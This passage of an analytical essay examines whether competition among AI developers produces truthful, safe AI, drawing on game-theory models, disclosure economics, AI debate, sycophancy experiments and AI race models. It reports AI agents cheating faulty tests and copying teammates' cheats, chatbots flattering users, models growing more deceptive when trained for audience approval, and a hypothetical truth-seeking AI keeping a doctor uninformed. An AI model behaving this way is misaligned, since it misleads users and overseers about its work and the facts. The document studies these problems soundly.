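| A | A | 10 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| A | B | 0 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| B | B | 10 | 4 | 16 | 10 |

Neither AI is aligned with the doctor. If a patient needs B, A's AI gets 6 points when the doctor prescribes A and only 4 when she prescribes B. But the two AIs' biases cancel, so their average payoff equals the doctor's payoff in every row.

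Now suppose drug A is better for 60 percent of patients, and the doctor knows only that. If A's AI is the only one on the market, its best policy is to tell her nothing, because she will then prescribe A to everyone. She averages 6 points, as she would with no AI, and A's AI averages 12.

B's AI then enters the market. It averages 0 points as long as the doctor prescribes A to everyone, and it could raise this to 8.8 by telling her the truth about each patient. It could do better still, averaging 9.6, by recommending B to everyone who needs B and to two-thirds of those who need A. These recommendations would be right half the time, so the doctor would have no reason to overrule them, and her average would return to 6. But this leaves A's AI with 2.4, which it can raise to 11.2 by telling the truth. Whenever the doctor is badly informed, one of the two AIs gains by informing her, so the situation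 is stable only when she knows which drug is better.

### The theorem and its proof

In the general version, any number of companies offer AIs, and each company's payoff depends on what the user does and on the state of the world. The companies commit to their AIs' behavior first, as a developer does when it releases a trained model. The user observes how each AI behaves, questions them and acts. Collina and colleagues assume that there are weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and adding up to 1, for which

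|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state of the world y. Here U₁ and U₂ are the companies' payoffs, u is the user's payoff, c is a constant and ε is the largest error. In words, some weighted average of the companies' payoffs tracks the user's payoff to within ε. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull, so the condition is that the user's interest lies in or near the convex hull of the companies' interests. Nobody needs to know the weights. They only have to exist.

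The main theorem concerns Nash equilibria, which are situations where no company could do better by changing its own AI while the others stay the same. In every equilibrium, the user does at least as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI, minus 2ε. The proof is short:

1. Take any equilibrium and imagine that one company replaces its AI with the one that would help the user most. She now does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned AI.
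2. The company does not gain from the switch, or it would already have made it. The same is true of every other company.
3. The weighted average of the companies' payoffs therefore does not rise either.
4. That average tracks the user's payoff to within ε before the switch and after it. So the switch cannot have helped her by more than 2ε, and she must have been doing nearly that well already.

The third step requires the switch to have the same result whichever company makes it. This holds if the helpful AI can tell the user her best action, since she would take that action no matter who suggested it.

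Two more theorems relax this requirement. In one, the user states her beliefs honestly in every round of conversation and usually chooses the action that looks best. The guarantee then has extra error terms, which shrink very slowly as the conversation gets longer. For a choice between two actions, the formula requires about 60 trillion rounds to bring the error in the user's estimates down to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90 percent reliability. This is a worst case, and real conversations may settle far sooner. In the other, the user compares all the AIs and then uses only the best one. The 2ε guarantee then holds without assuming anything about how much she can learn, because a company can always win her over by offering a more helpful AI.

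The theorems depend on the developers responding to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. The two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor says nothing, the defense lawyer obscures half of the guilty cases, and the judge averages 5/3 points out of a possible 2. Asking several biased AIs is therefore not enough if their developers ignore one another.

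A user may gain very little from an AI that has no rival. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) studied a single AI that knows the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions and gains whenever the user guesses yes. They proved that when the AI chooses the policy that is best for itself, its advice can raise the user's expected score by at most half. If the answers are statistically independent, the advice cannot raise the expected score at all.

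### Do real AIs meet the condition?

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of AIs match a person's values better than any single AI does. They had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, judge 1,000 moral scenarios as an everyday person would, and treated its scores as the user's values. They then reworded the instructions 100 ways to produce 100 imperfect copies. The best weighted combination had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single copy. When the target was average human film ratings, the reduction was over 70 percent. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' opinion poll answers better than the best single model did.

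The team also simulated small markets of up to six AIs. The user always got at least what the theorem guarantees, and adding a second AI significantly improved her result in most cases.

These tests are encouraging but easy. The 100 copies were all the same model, and in the moral scenarios so was the "human". The tests also measured average error, while the theorem limits the *largest* error over all actions and states. (Its proof needs the limit only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or with a perfectly aligned AI, which helps somewhat.)

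Collina and colleagues offer a reason to expect the condition to hold. If every developer tries to serve the user's interest but misses in its own random direction, the misses tend to cancel out. By their formula, with ten possible actions and ten states of the world, 415 independent AIs are enough to be 95 percent sure of an error below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With six AIs, which is closer to the number of frontier developers, the formula only puts the error below about 0.83. A few AIs can still meet the condition if their biases happen to oppose one another, as in the doctor's case, but random error alone won't make that happen.

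### Is one truth-seeking AI enough?

A single company that fully shares the user's interest is enough to meet the condition. If that company has a weight of 1 and all the others have 0, the weighted average is exactly the user's payoff, so the theorem guarantees her the best result however bad the others are. This is the closest the theory comes to Musk's claim that one good competitor makes a difference.

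However, a truth-seeking AI doesn't necessarily share the user's interest. Suppose the doctor has access to only one AI, and its sole goal is knowledge. It would learn most if she enrolled her patients in a trial of an untested third drug. The trial is worth 7 points to her whichever of the two existing drugs is better. If she doesn't know which is better, she prefers the trial to prescribing A, which is worth 6. If she knows, she prescribes the better drug and gets 10. The AI therefore gets its trial only by keeping her from learning which drug is better.

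Adding A's AI would not meet the condition either. When a patient needs B, the doctor gains 10 points by switching from A to B, but A's AI loses 2 and the truth-seeking AI gains nothing, so no weighted average of the two AIs' changes can be positive.

Musk could reply that he wants an AI that is honest with people as well as curious. An AI that always told the doctor which drug was better would get her 10 points, and so would Bengio's Scientist AI, which has no stake in what she prescribes. But she would benefit from consulting either AI even if it had no effect on its rivals. The theorem also concerns only how well the user does. In a market with several AIs, some can go on misleading people in equilibrium as long as the user can ignore them.

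### When one honest source forces the truth out

Older work in economics looks more directly at whether informants disclose what they know. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) considered parties who can withhold facts but cannot fake them. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed. For example, a buyer who knows that a seller could prove a product's quality will treat silence as a bad sign, which pushes the seller to disclose. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

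*Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) applies this to the press. The truth always comes out if, in every possible situation, at least one provider would prefer people to have accurate beliefs, and if people see every provider's reports. It can be a different provider each time, as when Democratic and Republican newspapers expose scandals in the opposing party. A single provider that *always* prefers people to have accurate beliefs would also be enough, which is very close to premise 2.

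The result depends on whether people can check the claims. If a chatbot misquotes a study or writes code with a security flaw, a rival can point to the passage or the line. But if a company says its AI has no hidden goals, a rival may have no way to show otherwise.

The honest source must also have the relevant information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give an example in which competition keeps everyone ignorant. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug will probably work. Each company can reveal how well its own drug works or say nothing. Their market shares are:

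| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 says nothing | 25% each | Company 1: 40%, Company 2: 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | Company 1: 20%, Company 2: 40% | 34% each |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does. So both stay silent and sell to 25 percent of patients, although both would sell to 34 percent if both revealed their results. A merger would leave patients better informed. If each company could also publish results on its rival's drug, it would gain by doing so, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

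Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that this difference holds generally. Competition is guaranteed not to leave people less informed than collusion would if and only if each informant can produce alone any additional information that all of them could produce together. If some informant has exclusive access to certain facts, the result depends on what everyone wants.

Frontier developers are more like the companies that can report only on their own drugs. Each knows things about its unreleased models that outsiders don't, including its safety test results, and a candid developer can publish only its own. Musk's July 2026 proposal that rival labs review one another's models before release would change this. Gentzkow and Kamenica's theorem is a better argument for that proposal than anything Musk has said about truth-seeking.

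They also describe a market with one public-spirited competitor. Two news organizations cover a breaking story, and each can be fast or thorough. Thorough reporting informs the public better, but the delay can reveal that a newsroom's reporters are slow. If one organization cares strongly about informing the public and the other doesn't, the first is thorough and the second is fast. The careful organization's expected share of future customers falls from a half to a quarter, and its rival's rises to three-quarters. The public learns more than if both were fast, but the rival benefits from the other's thoroughness without becoming more thorough itself.

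Competition can also bring out the truth when no competitor values truth for its own sake. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a simplified version of a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, in which a government tries to bribe news organizations to suppress a story. If all the others stayed silent, an organization that published the story would earn all the revenue from it, so the government has to offer every organization at least that much. If silence is worth 100 to the government and the story is worth 30 to an organization that publishes it alone, the government would pay 90 to bribe three organizations but not 120 to bribe four. Threats may work better than bribes, because a government that frightens every organization into silence never has to carry out its threats.

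More competitors also help in some other models. *Competitive Information Disclosure by Multiple Senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) found that each seller discloses more as the number of sellers grows, although disclosure becomes full only in the limit of infinitely many sellers. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), two competing senders together revealed more than one sender did.

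### Is a lie harder to defend than to refute?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, a way of using competition between AIs to find the truth about questions that people can't easily answer themselves. Two AIs take turns arguing about a claim, and a human judge picks the winner. Each AI is rewarded only for winning, so one gains exactly what the other loses. The hope, as Collina and colleagues summarize it, is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

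Suppose one AI falsely claims that a 200-page safety report shows a reactor design to be sound. A judge may not be able to check the whole report, but the opposing AI can point to a single calculation on page 83, and the judge needs to check only that. The dishonest AI has to defend every step against an honest opponent that needs to find only one error. If both AIs know this, honesty is the better strategy.

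This reasoning fails if the honest AI can't find the bad step, or if the judge can't recognize it. A dishonest debater could spread an error over so many small approximations that no single one looks wrong. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have studied on which problems an honest AI can win with limited computing power and only a few appeals to human judgment. In a debate, unlike in a market, someone sets the rules, requires both sides to answer each other and makes the judge listen to both.

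### Cheating spreads more easily than honesty

Experiments with groups of AI agents give less reason for optimism. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Vaid told them not to cheat, for example by writing code that just returned the answer the faulty test expected, and to report any task they could not complete. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

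When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that the tests had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The record showed them a method that worked, even though it also showed that the reviewer disapproved.

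Vaid also tested what honest agents can do about this, which bears more directly on premise 2. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. The share of cheaters reached 30 percent within a few rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12 percent when they posted warnings that the test was faulty. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two.

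Warnings also worked better when they came before the record showed that a cheat had succeeded. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the tests had accepted the cheat they had seen, but 82 percent did if it showed that the tests had accepted it. Honest agents could increase cheating if others saw them fail. When agents saw six honest teammates whose correct code had failed the test, 14 percent cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

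These agents were teammates, not rivals, and none gained by exposing another. The experiments therefore don't contradict the theorems, in which an agent benefits from exposing another. They do count against the looser idea that an honest AI improves the others just by being present. The honest agents helped when they spoke up, and they helped most before anyone had rewarded the cheat.

The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not be a stable difference between developers, because Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

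### Third parties, shared errors and collusion

The theorems of Collina and colleagues guarantee that the *user* gets what she wants. If she wants to make a weapon, the AIs in a market that meets the condition will help her about as well as a perfectly obedient AI would. A developer whose AI refuses to help protects the public only if no competitor will provide the same help. Competition to serve the user therefore contributes to dangers of this kind.

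The AIs in these models only give advice, and the user decides what to do. The theorems therefore don't apply to AI agents that act by themselves, or to Altman's 2015 idea that many good AIs would stop a bad one by force. Collina and colleagues also assume that each company fixes its AI's behavior in advance, and they warn that other models may fit better as AIs begin to remember and adapt over time.

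Competition does not correct a mistake that every competitor makes. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that additional newspapers add little if they all print the same wire stories, and AIs trained on much the same text may have the same false beliefs. Competitors can also share an interest. Two competing drug companies both lose if a doctor tells a patient to rest and take nothing, so any weighted average of their advice is still biased against rest. Similarly, every AI developer gains when people rely more on AI, so competition between developers is a poor safeguard against advice that encourages too much reliance.

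The user in this theory may stand for millions of people who want different things. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the theory to many users. If companies can tailor their AIs to each person, a version of the guarantee holds for everyone. If each company has to offer the same AI to all, there are equilibria in which users learn essentially nothing, because a company may withhold information from everybody to stop some users from acting on it. Even the guarantee for tailored AIs covers only what all the companies know, so it doesn't cover a danger that only one developer has discovered in its own model.

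A Nash equilibrium also assumes that companies do not make deals. In the doctor's case a deal would be pointless, because the two AIs' payoffs always add up to twice hers, so anything that hurts her lowers their combined payoff. But suppose the bias of A's AI is 20 points instead of 6. The doctor's interest is still a weighted average of the two payoffs, with weights of 3/13 and 10/13, so the theorem still applies. But when a patient needs B and the doctor prescribes A, A's side gains 30 points and B's side loses only 22. Company A could pay company B an amount worth 25 points to keep quiet, and both companies would gain while the patient got the wrong treatment.

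Finally, the user has to compare the AIs. She can safely rely on one if she has tested them all and chosen the one that serves her best, as in the third theorem. Real people may not do this, and much depends on what they look for when they choose. Gentzkow and Shapiro recount that during a bribery scandal in the 1870s, Americans who read only a Republican newspaper were much less likely to learn the important facts in the first weeks than those who read a Democratic one, although both were sold in the same cities. Someone who stays with one AI out of habit, or because it flatters her, is in the same position as the doctor who had only A's AI to ask.

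## Do customers reward truthful and safe AI?

Competition has made many ordinary products safer. A carmaker whose brakes fail loses buyers to one whose brakes work, and it may have to pay damages. If AI works the same way, a truth-seeking developer can stay in business by selling a better product, as premise 3 requires. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all at OpenAI at the time, concluded in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies have the same incentives to be careful as other companies, but that these incentives appear to be weaker.

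### How markets make products safer

Even a company that cares only about profit will spend money on safety if a dangerous product would lead customers to leave, courts to award damages or regulators to step in. For this to work, the company must know how dangerous its product is and expect to be in business long enough for its reputation to matter. Buyers must also be able to learn about the danger, either before they buy or from what happens to other people, and care enough to choose the safer product.

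Frontier AI meets these conditions unevenly. Users quickly notice when a chatbot invents train times or writes code that crashes, but they can't tell whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, or whether it behaves well only while its developer is testing it. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which consumers have no way to evaluate. Consumers can avoid a company after it causes an accident, but this is a poor method when a single accident could be catastrophic. The developer may not know the danger either, because neural networks are hard to interpret. A company that sincerely overestimates the safety of its model will spend too little on making it safe.

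Courts are limited in a different way, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million, so it would refuse to spend $1 billion to remove the risk. Courts do better with smaller harms that someone can trace to a product. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harms to children who used their services, and a New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to Fortune (2026). These cases concerned social media, but Meta and Google also make AI models and could face similar claims if their chatbots harmed users.

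Regulation can provide some of the incentives for safety that customers don't. Like AI developers, drug companies gain by reaching the market first, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, competition among drug companies is tolerable largely because of regulation and liability. They think AI is harder to regulate because regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology and companies can move to another country.

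All these pressures work better against harms to the buyer than against harms to other people. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the people in the car, who have a reason to pay for better ones, but also pedestrians, who have no say in which car the driver buys. Similarly, the people who buy facial recognition software are seldom the people whose privacy it threatens. Microsoft asked for regulation of the technology because safeguards may cost a company more than they bring in if nobody can hold it liable. A catastrophe caused by a hurried AI developer would also mostly harm people who had bought nothing from it, which is the hazard externality in models of an AI race. Customers can reward a developer for protecting other people, but they would have to do so out of conscience and be able to tell which developers protect them.

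### Do people want a truthful chatbot?

Customer pressure should be most effective against chatbots that mislead their users, because the person harmed is the buyer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. Experiments in which people use flattering and unflattering chatbots are less encouraging.

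In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured flattery in 11 AI models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time, although the forum had decided in every case that the poster had behaved badly.

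The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. About 1,600 imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either defended them or told them they were in the wrong. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated their own behavior about 25 percent more right than those who talked to the other one, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Some participants called the flattering chatbot objective or honest.

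Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, but their experiments did not offer people a truthful alternative. In the live conversations, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Condemning everyone is no more truthful than praising everyone, and people were, unsurprisingly, less keen to return to that chatbot. The researchers considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

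Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) offered a fairer choice in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them. Most (54.6 percent) chose the flattering version when asked which they would most like to continue with. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

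A majority preferred flattery, but 45 percent of a market is more than enough to sustain a developer. A bigger worry for premise 3 is that the preference may not wear off. In a three-week study by the same team, with 1,364 participants, people who used the flattering version felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), so the product did them some harm, but they showed no sign of holding it against the product.

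Personal advice seldom has a right answer, so these studies are better evidence about comfort than about truth. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy. They instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. They left a second version on its default settings and instructed two others to flatter, one mildly and one strongly. In a test where a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82 percent of the time, the default version 60 percent and the strongly flattering version 9 percent.

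Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether to make a four-day week standard, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version, which was the most reliable, scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the default scored 4.41 and 4.26. The experiment did not separate the effects of disagreement and coldness, so people may have been reacting to the accuracy-first version's cold manner. If so, a developer might win back some approval by making an accurate chatbot warmer. Neither flattering version scored significantly better than the default.

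*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that the market is not pushing AI toward ever more flattery. In the study, 1,500 people each faced some of 30 decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted an AI. The AI flattered them, giving 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who consulted the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. The AI also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 percent had predicted that AI advice would move people further apart. Users seem to expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the advice.

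When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI flatter more, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, although that last result was statistically weak. The team sent the same opening questions to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no tendency for newer models to flatter more.

These results are more consistent than they first appear. People preferred a default chatbot to one that resisted them, but gained nothing from one that flattered them more than the default did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be near users' "bliss point", the amount of flattery they like most. If they are right, developers have little reason to add flattery or to remove what is already there, since most people would like a less flattering model slightly less.

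### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed harmful ideas, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable".

The mistake came from listening to customers. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The resulting answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Users rated individual replies highly but disliked the chatbot trained on those ratings.

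Market discipline worked quickly here. Users noticed the flattery, the press reported it, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In a longer account that week, OpenAI concluded that it should test for personality faults as it would for any safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). But anyone could see this defect after a few replies. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the faulty update, and its subtler flattery had caused no such outcry.

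When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. This shows that some people will pay to keep a companion they like when a more capable model is available. The protest isn't evidence that they wanted extreme flattery, because they weren't asking for the April update that OpenAI had withdrawn.

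### Newspapers that confirm what readers believe

Before chatbots existed, economists had a theory of customers who like to see their beliefs confirmed. Good Authority's *Media Competition and Media Bias* (2008) explains that bias in the news can come from the supply side, meaning journalists and owners, or from the demand side, meaning readers. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) studied the demand side in *The Market for News*, assuming that readers have this preference and that newspapers can slant stories to satisfy it.

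A newspaper can slant a story without printing anything false. In an example from Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006), unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One paper reports that recession fears are growing and shows a line of people waiting for benefits. Another reports a turnaround and quotes a strategist who thinks the figure is good for stocks.

A small calculation shows why competition doesn't remove the slant. Suppose newspapers can present the economy anywhere on a scale from −10 for excellent to 10 for terrible, and the facts deserve a 2. Readers dislike both inaccuracy and contradiction, so a reader's dissatisfaction with a story is

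(report − facts)² + (report − belief)²

If every reader expects a 6, an accurate report of 2 gives them a dissatisfaction of 0 + 16 = 16, while a report of 4 gives them 4 + 4 = 8. A newspaper that prints 4 will therefore take readers from one that prints 2, unless the accurate paper is cheaper. When a second paper enters the market, it also prints 4, and the two compete on price, so readers pay less for the same slant.

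Now suppose that half the readers expect −2 instead. One newspaper can print 4 for the pessimists while the other prints 0 for the optimists, and each group gets the story it likes best. A reader who averages the two gets 2, the true value. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's full model, newspapers facing a divided public slant toward extreme positions, but a reader with access to every source could still get an unbiased view.

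Consulting several chatbots may not correct for their biases, because a chatbot can adapt to whoever is asking, while a newspaper prints one edition for all its readers. If every company's chatbot gives pessimists a 4, a pessimist who consults five of them will get five 4s. The theorem of Collina and colleagues applies only if the biases pull in different directions, and flattery always pulls toward the user's own view.

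The model also suggests that a chatbot could sell well on a reputation for truth without being truthful. Readers who enjoy a slant don't usually think of it as one. To a pessimist, the newspaper that prints 4 looks more reliable than the one that prints 2, just as some of Cheng's participants thought the flattering chatbot was honest. A developer could build a loyal following by calling itself truth-seeking and agreeing with a particular group of customers, and its sales figures wouldn't show whether customers were rewarding truthfulness or agreement.

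Gentzkow and Shapiro are more hopeful about competition, mostly because they also consider the supply side. More competitors make it harder for a government or an owner to bury a story, as in the bribery example. Competition is less dependable when readers themselves want the distortion. Gentzkow and Shapiro also tested Mullainathan and Shleifer's idea by measuring the political slant of American newspapers, as The Economist reported in 2008. They found that a paper's slant followed its readers' politics much more closely than its owner's identity.

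This supports part of Musk's case. If one company dominated AI and its owner wanted the chatbot to hide something, a competitor would give users somewhere else to look, though it would do much less for users who would rather not know.

### Customers who pay for accuracy

A business that acts on a wrong answer loses money, while someone misled by a slanted story about unemployment loses almost nothing. Suppose an insurer uses AI to process 100,000 claims a month, and each mistake costs it $30. A model with a 1 percent error rate would make 2,000 fewer mistakes a month than one with a 3 percent error rate, so the insurer should be willing to pay up to $60,000 a month more for it. The insurer gains nothing from a model's praise, and it can find out which model is more accurate by checking a sample of claims. It can also change supplier if the answers get worse.

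Premise 3 is most plausible for buyers like these. They meet most of the conditions that make ordinary products safer, and a developer that reduced its error rate would have something to sell them whether or not the public enjoyed talking to its chatbot. The same reasoning applies to programmers, who can see whether their code runs.

It is harder to show that a reputation for safety or honesty wins sales. Anthropic is the most suggestive case. According to Fortune, it has done more public work on the dangers of sycophancy than any other leading AI company, and Musk conceded in July 2026 that it led the field. This work has evidently not ruined its business. But Anthropic also sells very capable models, and its revenue would be the same whether customers came for capability or honesty. Separating the two would require comparing equally capable models with different safety records.

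A business that pays for accuracy may want it only for itself. An insurer needs correct information about its claims, but it might be happy for its advertisements to mislead. An AI that writes those advertisements would satisfy the insurer while deceiving people who aren't the AI developer's customers.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when developers train AI to win over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each task, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and picked a favorite. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages and, in one version of the method, on the audience's comments too. They instructed the models to remain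 truthful.

The table gives the results for the version that used comments. A model that had learned nothing would win 50 percent of contests against the untrained model. "Deceptive" means misrepresentation of the product in the sales setting and disinformation in the other two.

| Setting | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
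| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. After training, one model described a watch case as silicone though the product description didn't mention silicone, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Other bad behavior also increased. The share of campaign statements with populist rhetoric rose from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama, and both models encouraged harmful behavior slightly more often on social media.

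Most of these changes are small. Across 1,024 test products, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to about 13, while its sales hardly improved. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different ways of training Llama. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Qwen's social media posts are the most worrying case, because disinformation nearly tripled alongside the largest gain in popularity. Llama is the exception, since it became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

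The audience was also simulated. El and Zou checked only the sales result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. This confirms that the training worked on humans in sales, but not for votes or social media. Neither the simulated shoppers nor the real ones received the product. Someone who buys a silicone watch case and gets a plastic one can return it, leave a bad review and shop elsewhere next time. The experiment leaves out these consequences, so it probably overstates how much deception helps sellers in a market with repeat customers. It may represent elections and news feeds more accurately, because voters and readers who have been fooled often never find out.

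Any protection deceived shoppers have comes partly from law. El and Zou point out that American consumer protection law prohibits deceptive sales practices, so a business that used a deceptive pitch could get into legal trouble even if the shopper never complained to the developer.

A developer that is candid about the dangers of its own models has a harder time selling them than one that is merely accurate. If it publishes an alarming test result and its rivals publish nothing, a casual customer may conclude that its model is the dangerous one. Large companies and governments may distrust the rivals' silence and demand the missing results, as Milgrom and Roberts expected sophisticated buyers to do, but someone choosing a chatbot on a phone probably won't.

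## Why do models of an AI race predict that competition weakens safety?

Customers give developers little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and a race may give them a reason to risk one. Alexander made this point in 2015 with his race between the careful Dr. Good and the hasty Dr. Amoral. Researchers had begun modeling such races mathematically in 2013. Their models are relevant to premise 4, which weighs the benefit of adding a racer against the harm. The models suggest how large the harm could be and show when racing stops or does little damage.

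### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, because no other team builds an AI.

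A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.2, both know this, and e is 0.5. The leader would like to take complete precautions, which would give it a score of 0.5. But the weaker team could then win with a safety level just under 0.7, for a payoff of almost 0.7, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent risk of disaster. At that level the weaker team no longer gains by undercutting the leader, because it would have to drop to 0.3 to win, and 0.3 is also what it expects if it loses (0.5 × 0.6).

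In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

s = lead / e

With a lead of 0.3, the risk rises to 70 percent if enmity is 1 and falls to zero if enmity is 0.3 or less. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of only 0.1, the risk is 80 percent. The weaker team never wins these races, but its presence causes all of the risk. Both teams would prefer the leader to win with complete precautions. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, this would raise the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the weaker team's from 0.3 to 0.5. But the weaker team can't credibly promise not to take advantage of the leader's precautions.

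### More teams, more enmity, more information

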